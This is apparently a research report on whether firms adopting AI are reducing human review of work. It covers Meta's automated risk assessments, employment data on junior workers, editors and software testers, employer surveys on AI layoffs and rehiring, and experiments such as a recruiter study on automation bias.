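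It is difficult to tell from failures after release whether less thorough code review does harm. Over five days in November 2026, seven organizations had major outages, including Microsoft and the US aviation regulator, which grounded every departure in the country for more than four hours. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, accepts this and concludes that people had written and reviewed the faulty software in the traditional way. That goes a little further than Microsoft's statement, which leaves open whether a programmer had help from AI. Either way, an outage by itself is not evidence that a company has cut review.

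The error in the Microsoft case stayed hidden for more than three months. Microsoft released the faulty change in July, and it sat in the company's systems around the world until a particular pattern of traffic made the servers lock up. He and colleagues measured quality by the rate at which programmers undid completed changes, a measure that would not have detected Microsoft's bug at any point that summer.

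Reviewers can also fall behind when the number of items stays the same but each one needs more checking. Rachel Andrew manages a team of writers who edit and publish technical documentation for Google's Chrome browser. In February 2026, she described how their work had changed in *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*. When an engineer sent in a draft, her editors used to assume the technical content was right and concentrate on making it clear. Now they receive polished drafts that contain mistakes. Sometimes an expert has used AI to improve the wording and hasn't noticed that it also altered the code. Sometimes the expert is under pressure to be more productive and has relied on AI to research an unfamiliar subject.

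Her editors therefore have to check whether a function described in a draft exists, which takes more time and technical knowledge. If editing a draft for clarity takes two hours and checking its facts takes another hour, a team needs 50% more editors to handle the same number of drafts. Andrew says her approach depends on having enough people, but she doesn't say whether Chrome hired any. She had seen no serious error get through at Chrome, and she increasingly uses AI in her own editing. This is one manager's experience, but it shows that engineers can save time on drafting while editors spend more time on checking, which a count of documents or reviewers would miss.

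### Meta's product risk reviews

Until 2025, risk assessors at Meta had to review new features for Facebook and Instagram before release. They considered whether a feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or help spread false claims, and they could hold up the release. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for NPR, describes internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments.

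Under Meta's new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done this. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request human review. Meta was therefore replacing a human reviewer partly with AI and partly with self-checking. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-checking.

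Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and leaving "novel and complex issues" to people. But the documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta neither confirmed nor denied NPR's details when Fortune (2025) asked. Both accounts could be true if a routine change to a teenager's account settings counts as low-risk. In that case, whether a person reviews a change depends on who classifies its risk, and the team that wants to launch it now does much of the classifying.

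Legal duties had only a limited effect. According to current and former employees, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, required Meta to conduct privacy reviews, yet the company planned to automate most of its assessments. Its Irish headquarters was to keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union, which Allyn and Bond suggest might somewhat insulate European users from the change.

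Within five months, in October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, who ran the program, told staff that the company had moved from manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process and that "we don't need as many roles." Few companies have been so direct about replacing reviewers. However, Protti was describing automation in general, which can include ordinary software that applies fixed rules. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) also reports that Meta cut 600 jobs from its AI division the same week, so it was not singling out reviewers. Without knowing the size of the risk teams before the layoffs, we cannot tell whether Meta cut them more deeply than the engineers whose work they checked.

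The new process was in use by March 2026. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and focus on the hardest problems. The goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default." He argues that the system finds problems earlier, while engineers are still writing the code, and applies the rules more consistently. Both are plausible advantages over an assessor who sees the product only when it is nearly finished. He does not say how many risks the system misses, or how many the human assessors used to miss.

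His description also leaves open how much the experts still read. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Suppose the number is 30,000 and AI does the first pass on 90 percent of them, or 27,000. If an expert checks every result, each product still gets a human review, though perhaps a hurried one. If experts audit a 5 percent sample, they read 1,350, and the other 25,650 products or features are released each year based only on the assessments of an AI system and the team that built them.

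## Employment data on entry-level and review jobs

Payroll records and official job counts cover millions of workers, so they give a better idea of how common job losses are than case reports, which overrepresent companies that make news. In the United States, employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI has weakened since 2022, apparently because employers are hiring fewer of them, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Economists know much less about reviewers because the records sort workers by age, seniority or occupation, none of which reliably shows who checks other people's work.

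### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. It ranks occupations by how much AI could help with their tasks, then compares how employment has changed at each age since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

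Between 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by economists, reports that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

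Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. The shortfall shrinks when they account for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. It also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes high rates a less convincing explanation.

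*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't, using LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up less than 4 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Adopters were hiring fewer juniors, and the juniors they already employed became less likely to leave.

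Neither study reports on reviewers separately, but reviewers tend to be experienced, so the result for senior staff is relevant. It suggests that firms adopting AI were not dismissing experienced people in large numbers. A firm with few reviewers could still dismiss them all without the data showing it. If 5 of its 100 senior employees are full-time reviewers, it can replace them with five senior salespeople and still have 100 senior employees.

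Some of the lost junior work may also have been checking. Hosseini and Lichtinger include debugging code and reviewing legal documents in their examples of entry-level tasks, and they find that tasks AI can do are disappearing from junior job advertisements at firms that have adopted AI.

### Doubts about the role of AI

Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but AI adoption doesn't seem to explain it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, customer support specialists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Employment of young workers fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. The average effect on chatbot users' earnings and hours was close to zero,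 and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

The Danish and American results may differ because the researchers define adoption differently. Hiring someone to build AI into the business is a bigger commitment than encouraging chatbot use, which an employer can do with an email. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when AI tools could do much less than they can now.

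The Danish survey also found that AI was creating some new checking work. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the tools when their employers did nothing to promote them, compared with about 17 percent when employers did. Some of these tasks involved reviewing AI output for quality and compliance, while others involved drafting content or fitting the tools into existing work. This is only modest evidence against the claim that firms cut review when they adopt AI, because it doesn't show how many hours people spent checking or whether those hours kept up with output.

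A general slowdown in hiring can also look like the replacement of juniors, according to research reviewed in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). For example, an employer might have 40 workers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age. Every year ten of them turn 26, and the employer hires ten 22-year-olds. If it stops all hiring for a year, it will have 30 workers in this age group, a drop of 25 percent, even though it dismissed nobody and may not have planned to replace juniors in particular.

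Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, test the American findings against two public sources. They calculate how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind their employment in other jobs, then subtract the same figure for older workers. The gap is about 16 percent in official industry data through the end of 2025 and about 12 percent in a household survey through September 2026. Combining the survey's data differently reduces the survey gap to 2 percent, which could easily be chance.

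The same calculation gives gaps of about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 percent for the 2008–09 recession. Young workers in these jobs therefore lost as much ground before generative AI existed. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, while this time their employment has held steady or risen slightly. Meng and Chen conclude that the youngest workers probably have less access to exposed jobs, but that public data can't show whether AI is the reason. They also cite research that found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, hired more entry-level software engineers.

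### Counts of reviewers and production staff

The US government counts editors and software testers separately from writers and software developers, so we can compare their employment. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest figures with its 2024 counts, as republished in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, *Colorado Employment Trends* and a careers website's *Writers and Authors*. The 2024 figure for developers is the Bureau's combined total for developers and testers, minus the testers.

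| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Jobs in 2025 | Change | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 115,800 | 105,000 | −9% | −1% |
| Writers and authors | 135,400 | 140,300 | +4% | 0% |
| Software testers | 201,700 | 187,600 | −7% | +6% |
| Software developers | 1,693,800 | 1,717,800 | +1% | +10% |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of reviewers fell in both industries, while the number of production staff (writers and developers) rose. The number of developers per tester increased from 8.4 to 9.2. At face value, these figures support the claim that employers are cutting review more deeply than production. They also give some reason to doubt that AI is replacing production staff.

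But these counts are a poor guide to year-to-year changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases them largely on a survey of employers, and each edition pools three years of responses (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The May 2025 edition replaced responses from November 2021 and May 2022 with ones from November 2024 and May 2025. If the Bureau simply averaged the responses, a 7 percent drop in testers would mean that the new responses showed about 21 percent fewer testers than the ones they replaced. Its actual method is more complicated, but some of the apparent one-year drop may date from the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

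The count of writers is even less reliable. About 65 percent of writers are self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, and the employer survey leaves them out. The Bureau's *Careers in Reading* gives a count of 150,700 writers in 2023, so the number fell by 10 percent the next year and then rose by 4 percent. Many writers are novelists or screenwriters, so the count is little help in judging what happens when a publisher replaces its staff writers.

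Editing jobs were also under pressure from causes other than AI. Newspapers employ 12 percent of editors, and the Bureau attributes the fall it projects in editing jobs to the decline of print. By contrast, it expects AI to reduce demand for writers.

The comparison for software is different with computer programmers, another production occupation. The Bureau counts programmers, who turn developers' designs into working code, separately from developers. Their numbers fell by 13 percent in a year, from 139,400 in 2023 (O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*) to 121,200 in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*), compared with 7 percent for testers. The Bureau projected a further 6 percent decline in programmers by 2034, partly because of AI.

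However, the government finds nearly three times as many programmers when it surveys households instead of employers. *Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 325,000 full-time programmers in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025. Employers probably classify many self-described programmers as developers. A researcher could therefore find that production jobs in software were growing or shrinking, depending on the job title and survey used.

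The ten-year projections provide even less information about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. In one year, the Bureau cut its growth projection from 10 to 6 percent for testers and from about 16 to 10 percent for developers. It also changed its projection for editors from a 1 percent gain to a 1 percent loss.

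Some projections show production and checking jobs declining together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* lists both customer service representatives and credit checkers among the occupations projected to shrink. Employers that use the same software to answer customers and check applications may be able to cut both kinds of work in one decision.

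### Checking that job titles hide

Most of the human checking in software probably comes from people whose job title is developer. If each of the 1.72 million American developers spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code, which is less than the median in Newman and colleagues' survey, they would do 8.6 million hours of review a week. All 187,600 testers, at 40 hours each, would work 7.5 million. If developers cut their reviewing time by a fifth, the loss would equal the work of about 43,000 testers, with no change in the number of developers.

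Changes in job titles can also look like job losses in employment data. When Microsoft made its remaining testers software engineers, the number of people counted as testers fell and the number counted as developers rose, including any who kept testing.

Publishing has a similar problem. O*NET OnLine's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers* lists "Copy Editor" as a sample job title for proofreaders, although the category excludes people whose main duty is editing copy. The Bureau describes copy editors as a type of editor. There were only about 12,000 proofreaders in 2024, according to a careers website's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers*, so reclassifying 1,200 copy editors from editors to proofreaders would raise the number of proofreaders by 10 percent and lower the number of editors by about 1 percent.

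Editors also rewrite articles, develop story ideas and plan pages, so the number of editors doesn't show how much checking they do.

Data from freelance platforms could avoid some of these problems because clients advertise editing and writing as separate tasks, but two widely cited studies don't report separate results for editing and proofreading. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that freelancers in the most affected fields got about 2 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5 percent less after the release of ChatGPT. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that advertisements for writing work fell by about 30 percent relative to those for work that is harder to automate.

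Figures that combine writing and editing jobs could hide growth in editing. If clients used to post 100 writing jobs and 20 editing jobs, and now post 60 and 30, total demand has fallen by 25 percent while demand for editors has risen by half. That would happen if clients had AI write drafts and paid people to correct them. Demand for editors could also fall, since AI can proofread a human draft as easily as it can write one.

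### How fewer juniors could lead to fewer reviewers

Employers that replace entry-level workers with AI can reduce the future supply of reviewers without dismissing any now, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it, as in Gan's model. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, and expect a shortage of experts just when their checking is most valuable. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse," in which experts help train AI to replace them by recording what they know.

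A cut in junior hiring can take years to reduce the number of experienced reviewers. In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 experienced reviewers, 5 percent leave each year. The industry hires 100 juniors a year, and half of them stay for the five years it takes to qualify, so 50 new reviewers replace the 50 who leave. Employers then halve their junior hiring. The number of reviewers stays at 1,000 for five years because the juniors hired earlier are still qualifying. After that, only 25 people qualify each year. The industry has about 890 reviewers ten years after the cut and 730 after twenty, and the number eventually settles at 500. If the amount of work to check doubled in the first ten years, the number of reviewers per unit of work would fall by 56 percent.

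The losses that Hosseini and Lichtinger measured are much smaller than half. If 9 percent fewer people qualified each year, the industry would still have 910 reviewers in the long run. Even that loss would occur only if the hiring cuts lasted. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case hiring could recover if AI falls short of their expectations.

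Economists have identified two reasons employers may not protect their own supply of reviewers. The first is that AI can reduce the value of the work juniors exchange for training. In Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo's model of apprenticeship, beginners can't afford to buy an expert's knowledge, so they do routine work in exchange for it. For example, a junior editor might do work worth $70,000 a year to a publisher for a salary of $50,000, while a senior editor spends $20,000 worth of time teaching them. If AI cuts the value of the junior's work to $35,000, the publisher can pay at most $15,000 without losing money, and few juniors could live on that. Training then stops, even if a fully trained editor would be worth far more than the training costs. If AI also raises what trained editors earn, some juniors may accept lower pay or borrow money.

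The other reason is that much of the benefit of training goes to someone else. Enrique Ide models how practical knowledge passes from one generation of workers to the next and finds that competing firms automate too much early-career work. Output rises at first, but later workers have fewer skills. Ide also finds that AI assistants can partly make up for lost training, though they may give juniors less reason to learn.

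Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) model firms' hiring decisions in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*. In their basic model, a firm can always hire an experienced worker at the market wage, so it has no reason to train juniors for its own future needs. But if no firm trains juniors, there will be no new experienced workers to hire. When AI makes workers more productive, firms temporarily stop hiring juniors, which creates a "lost cohort" and later a shortage of seniors. Firms then hire more juniors to compensate, and after a large shock they may alternate between shortage and surplus several times before the old balance returns.

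This is more hopeful than the Missing Junior Loop because Friebel and colleagues assume that juniors do the same tasks as seniors, only more slowly. A shortage of seniors therefore makes firms want juniors again. But if AI does the routine work and only experienced people can check it, a shortage of reviewers gives firms less reason to hire beginners. Firms might still hire some as trainees, but they would have to pay to train them and would get little useful work from them.

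One pattern in the payroll data fits the worry about lost training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge learned from books and written procedures, while it has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. If reviewing depends on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring, employers now want more of it while giving fewer people the chance to acquire it.

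### Whether AI could train reviewers faster

Catalini and colleagues also describe a possible remedy they call synthetic practice, in which AI generates realistic exercises and gives immediate feedback. A trainee editor might work through 500 articles with planted errors in a few months and see more serious mistakes than a junior at a newspaper would in years. In Friebel and colleagues' model, faster learning permanently reduces the number of juniors that firms employ for each senior, so a fall in junior employment could reflect better training.

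But faster training can't fully make up for less hiring. In the earlier example, the industry hired 100 juniors a year and 50 of them qualified. If it hires only 50 and trains them faster, fewer will leave before they finish, but even if 80 percent qualify, the industry will gain 40 new reviewers instead of 50. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at adopting firms were promoted slightly more often, but the increase was small compared with the drop in hiring. A promotion also doesn't prove that someone has learned to find errors.

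Friebel and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how AI affects learning. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that AI assistance helped less experienced workers improve faster. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it but worse on exams without it. The exam result may matter more for reviewers, because a reviewer who depends on AI is likely to miss the errors that AI misses.

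A direct test would follow juniors for several years. Employers could randomly assign some to AI-assisted practice and others to traditional junior work, then measure how many known errors each group catches when reviewing without AI. If people with two years of AI-assisted practice caught as many errors as people with five years of traditional experience, the industry could safely employ fewer juniors at a time. Employers would also need to record how many juniors stayed long enough to become reviewers.

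Researchers would need better employment records to learn whether enough people are entering training. Meng and Chen call for data on recruitment, replacement and departures at individual employers, linked to how much AI each employer was using beforehand. If the data also included the hours employees spend checking work, researchers could see whether an employer that stopped hiring juniors also reduced review or had senior staff do more of it.

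## Surveys of firms on job cuts, checking and rehiring

In surveys, managers can report how much AI output people check and why their employer cut jobs, information that payroll records don't contain. Their answers suggest that organizations vary widely in how much they check, that many cut jobs or hiring before AI could do the work, and that some later rehired people, partly because the AI needed more oversight than they had expected. None of these surveys counts reviewers separately from production staff.

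### How much AI output people check

The best-known figures on human review come from McKinsey's *The state of AI*. Among respondents whose organizations used generative AI, 27 percent said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20 percent or less. McKinsey collected the 1,491 responses in July 2024, so they are more than two years old, although people often cite the survey as being from 2025.

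Checking 20 percent of AI output can be an increase or a decrease in the share of work reviewed. Call center analysts typically listened to less than a fifth of human agents' calls, so checking a fifth of a chatbot's answers is an increase, while a publisher that used to edit every article and now edits a fifth of them has cut review drastically. McKinsey gives no figures for the same organizations before they adopted AI, so its survey can't show whether they review a larger or smaller share than before. It also gives no figures for the time spent on review, and a manager could truthfully report that employees review everything when they only skim it.

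The share of organizations that review all their output can also differ greatly from the share of output that people review. Suppose one firm produces 100 items and checks them all, while another produces 10,000 and checks 10 percent. Half of the firms then review everything, but people check only 11 percent of the items.

Respondents in legal, business and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees reviewed everything. Liability may be one reason, since a client can sue a law firm over bad advice. Law firms were also used to having senior staff read junior staff's work.

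In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked whether organizations had determined how and when AI output needs a human in the loop. Those that earned the most from AI were more likely to say yes. But such a policy can reduce checking as well as increase it, because it also determines which outputs don't need human review.

People who use AI do some of the checking themselves. In a survey of 1,005 Canadian workers by the staffing firm Robert Half, employees using generative AI reported spending 33 percent of their time on a task checking accuracy and refining the result, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Refining includes rewriting, so finding errors takes less than 33 percent of the time, and this checking does not add a second reader.

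### Cutting jobs before AI can do the work

In 2026 the Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm, reported a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Only 2 percent of organizations had made large job cuts tied to AI they had put to use, but almost 60 percent had already reduced or frozen hiring because they expected AI to raise productivity (Bacudo, 2026, *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*).

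The institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value*, overstates the contrast. The 2 percent covers only large cuts, while the 60 percent includes smaller ones and, according to Bacudo, hiring freezes. The institute also sells advice on getting value from AI, so it benefits if executives believe they are measuring that value badly.

Even so, cutting jobs early matters for review because a company that hasn't yet used AI for a job can't know how often the AI will get it wrong. In the earlier example, a $20 review is worth $12 to the firm at an error rate of 2 percent and $48 at 8 percent. A publisher that expects a 2 percent error rate would dismiss its editors to save $8 per article. If the rate turns out to be 8 percent, the publisher loses $28 per article and has dismissed the people most likely to notice. A hiring freeze is less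 risky because the editors stay, although they may have less time to edit if they also have to do the work of the juniors the publisher didn't hire.

Some employers seem to have cut jobs without studying the work closely. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed 300 US human resources managers in September 2025. Of the companies that had made layoffs, 23 percent had relied on general assumptions about AI instead of analyzing specific roles, according to Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). The research firm Forrester reports in *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* that nine out of ten clients whose chief executives want to replace staff with AI have no tested AI application ready to do the work. That figure is an impression from conversations with clients, who may have come to Forrester because they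 were unprepared.

Managers have also overestimated how soon AI would shrink their workforces. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent expected AI to reduce their organization's total employment within a year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14 percent of respondents at organizations using AI reported such a decline. They found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Yet 39 percent now expect a decline in the coming year.

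Estimates of how many companies have already cut jobs vary even more:

- Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Among those that had tried AI or autonomous technology, 80 percent reported workforce reductions, whether or not the technology was producing returns, according to Fortune (2026).
- The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and its partners received 603 responses from financial executives in late 2025. Atlanta Fed's *How might AI change the workplace* (2026) reports little evidence that AI had reduced employment or that executives expected it to do so soon.

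Gartner surveyed very large companies, and larger companies are more likely to cut jobs when AI saves time, according to McKinsey. The questions also differ. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about total employment and counted changes of less than 3 percent as no change, so a company could dismiss a small review team without appearing among their 14 percent. The Atlanta Fed's result is more credible than most because the bank has no workforce services to sell, but it too asked about total employment.

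Managers' stated reasons for layoffs are also unreliable. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59 percent said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble, according to NJBIA's *Survey finds 6 in 10 companies make AI the scapegoat for layoffs*.

### Regret and rehiring

Orgvue surveyed 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organizations in February and March 2025 for *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). Thirty-nine percent said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55 percent of that group admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. Those who admitted wrong decisions were about 250 people, or 21 percent of everyone surveyed. The survey is the clearest source for the claim in many news stories that 55 percent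 of employers regret laying people off because of AI.

A leader who made "wrong decisions" may have cut the wrong roles, or handled the cuts badly, without regretting the decision to cut. Careerminds, which sells career services for laid-off workers, found a similar distinction in *AI-led layoffs* (2026), its survey of 600 human resources professionals whose organizations had recently made layoffs. Forty-one percent said they would definitely approach AI layoffs differently, and another 50 percent said they would make only selective changes, such as choosing different roles.

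Some reports credit the 55 percent figure to Forrester. The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* cites only Forrester, while IBTimes UK's *55% of Companies That Slashed Jobs for AI Now Regret It* (2026) cites Forrester and Orgvue as two sources that agree. Forrester's public summary of its predictions for 2026 does not include the figure. Forrester may have its own survey in the full report, which it sells to clients, or it may have repeated Orgvue's number. Until someone identifies a second sample, it is safer to assume that the figure comes from a single survey.

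By contrast, the claim that 32 percent of employers have rehired comes from two separate surveys. One is Orgvue's survey of 300 US managers. The other appears in Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era* and covers managers who rehired for "the same or a similar role," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026). Its sample was apparently the 2,000 or more hiring managers in Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*. But that article says that 3 in 10 employers cut positions and later restored them, which would be a share of all employers. If half of 1,000 employers had cut positions, 32 percent of the employers that made cuts would be 160, while 3 in 10 of all employers would be 300.

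Employment records provide a check on these surveys. Visier, a workforce software company, analyzed data covering 2.4 million employees (Axios, *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*, 2025) and found that employers rehired 5.3 percent of the people they had terminated (HRD, *When AI redundancies backfire*).

| Source | Sample | Result | Group that the percentage describes |
|---|---|---|---|
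| Orgvue | 300 US human resources managers | 32% rehired staff | Organizations that cut jobs to save money with AI |
| Robert Half, US | Apparently over 2,000 hiring managers | 32% restored positions | Managers who cut positions after adopting AI |
| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% restored positions | Managers who cut positions after adopting AI |
| Careerminds | 600 human resources professionals | 68% rehired for at least a quarter of the jobs cut | Organizations that had made AI-led layoffs |
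| Visier | Records of 2.4 million employees | 5.3% returned | Terminated employees, whatever the reason |

Visier's low figure is compatible with the others because it counts workers rather than companies. If 100 companies each cut 100 jobs and 32 of them each restored ten, 32 percent of the companies would have rehired, but only 3.2 percent of the jobs would have come back. Visier also counts only people who return to their old employer, so it misses jobs that go to someone new.

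Careerminds' result is harder to reconcile with the two 32 percent figures because it is more than twice as high despite a stricter test. Careerminds also overstates one finding. It claims in a heading that 75 percent of organizations found that AI layoffs cost more than they saved, but only 31 percent of respondents said so, and another 42 percent broke even. Orgvue, Robert Half and Careerminds all sell services to employers that are planning, making or reversing job cuts, so each has a reason to publicize employers' regret.

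### Forecasts of rehiring

Gartner (2026) predicted in September that by 2029, employers will need to rehire 30 percent of the employees they laid off to replace with AI, often at a much higher cost. Gartner, which advises executives, gave no sample or method for this forecast, so it adds nothing to the survey evidence on what employers have done.

Gartner (2026) had earlier predicted that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. That forecast is about companies and the later one is about employees, so both could come true. If 100 companies each laid off 100 people, and half of those companies each rehired 60, they would restore 30 percent of the jobs. Gartner had also surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, according to National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due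 to AI*. Only a fifth of them, about 64, had cut agents because of AI, which is the kind of cut the forecast covers.

In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester also expects employers to reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, but to refill the jobs offshore or at lower wages. Gartner expects rehiring to be expensive. Both could be right if recruiting and training people costs more than employers save on their pay. If Forrester is right, a publisher could restore an editor's job but fill it with someone less experienced, who might catch fewer errors.

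### Whether employers rehired reviewers

The closest evidence is a Canadian survey in which Robert Half asked managers why they had restored positions. According to Canadian HR Reporter, 38 percent said AI had required more human oversight and quality control than expected, and the same share said demand for their products or services had grown.

The ranking of the reasons means little, because managers could choose several and between 33 and 38 percent chose each of the eight that the article lists. If only a few hundred managers had restored positions, chance could explain differences that small. If the 38 percent is a share of the managers who restored positions, only about 13 percent of those who had cut positions both restored some and gave oversight as a reason.

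About 55 percent of respondents to a Careerminds survey said that AI had needed more human oversight than they had anticipated, the most common reason that layoffs fell short of expectations. Economists who expect AI to raise the value of human judgment would predict this result. It also suggests that many employers underestimated the cost of checking when they decided to cut jobs.

An employer can add checking without hiring a dedicated reviewer. It can bring back a support agent who answers customers and also monitors the chatbot, or it can give the checking to the remaining staff. A third of the Canadian managers cited burnout or strain among remaining staff as a reason for restoring positions, so some employers may have given those staff the checking before they rehired.

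Some employers have created oversight jobs. In McKinsey's 2024 survey, 13 percent of respondents at organizations using AI said their organizations had hired AI compliance specialists in the past year, and 6 percent said they had hired AI ethics specialists. These specialists may spend more time writing rules than reading output. New job titles could also hide a move from production to review. If a company dismissed a support agent and then rehired them to check a chatbot's answers, it would have added a reviewer, but a survey about rehiring could record only that a support job had come back.

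## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

Employers who say AI needed more oversight than they expected rarely know what share of errors that oversight catches, though its value depends on this. A firm loses little by dismissing reviewers who catch few errors, and it may be sound to replace human reviewers with an AI reviewer that catches as many errors for less money. Experiments can measure the share of errors caught because researchers know in advance where the errors are.

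### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In an early experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check less carefully when the AI is more accurate, as one would expect from automation bias. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job, judging only whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics. The applications described people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

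The averages below cover the 32 applications that counted toward the results, adjusted for differences among recruiters.

| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85 percent system followed its advice more often than those with the 75 percent system and spent 11 seconds less on each application, but their decisions were no more accurate. The one-point accuracy gap in favor of the weaker AI could easily be chance. The gap was clearer, with borderline statistical significance, in a score that also reflected recruiters' confidence.

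People often cite the experiment as a warning against careless reviewers, but it also supports having no reviewers. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, and that the recruiters' changes lowered this to 74 percent. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect system overruled it about 15 percent of the time, almost always wrongly. Collins also doubts that the main result would replicate. The instructions described the two imperfect systems with slightly different wording as well as different numbers, so it is unclear which difference the recruiters were reacting to.

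The recruiters had little useful information, since a résumé is weak evidence of mathematical skill. An editor often has better information. The reporter who had written that the Boise brewery would stay open knew a fact that the AI had got wrong, and a reviewer with that kind of knowledge can improve on a system that is usually right.

### People checking AI output

More recent experiments suggest that people miss many of AI's mistakes even when checking is their only task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the ratings the experts judged. The experts objected to 44 percent of those errors and to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the errors off by four points but only 29 percent of those off by two. They usually kept their own ratings, though, revising them in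 only 21 percent of the cases with a planted error.

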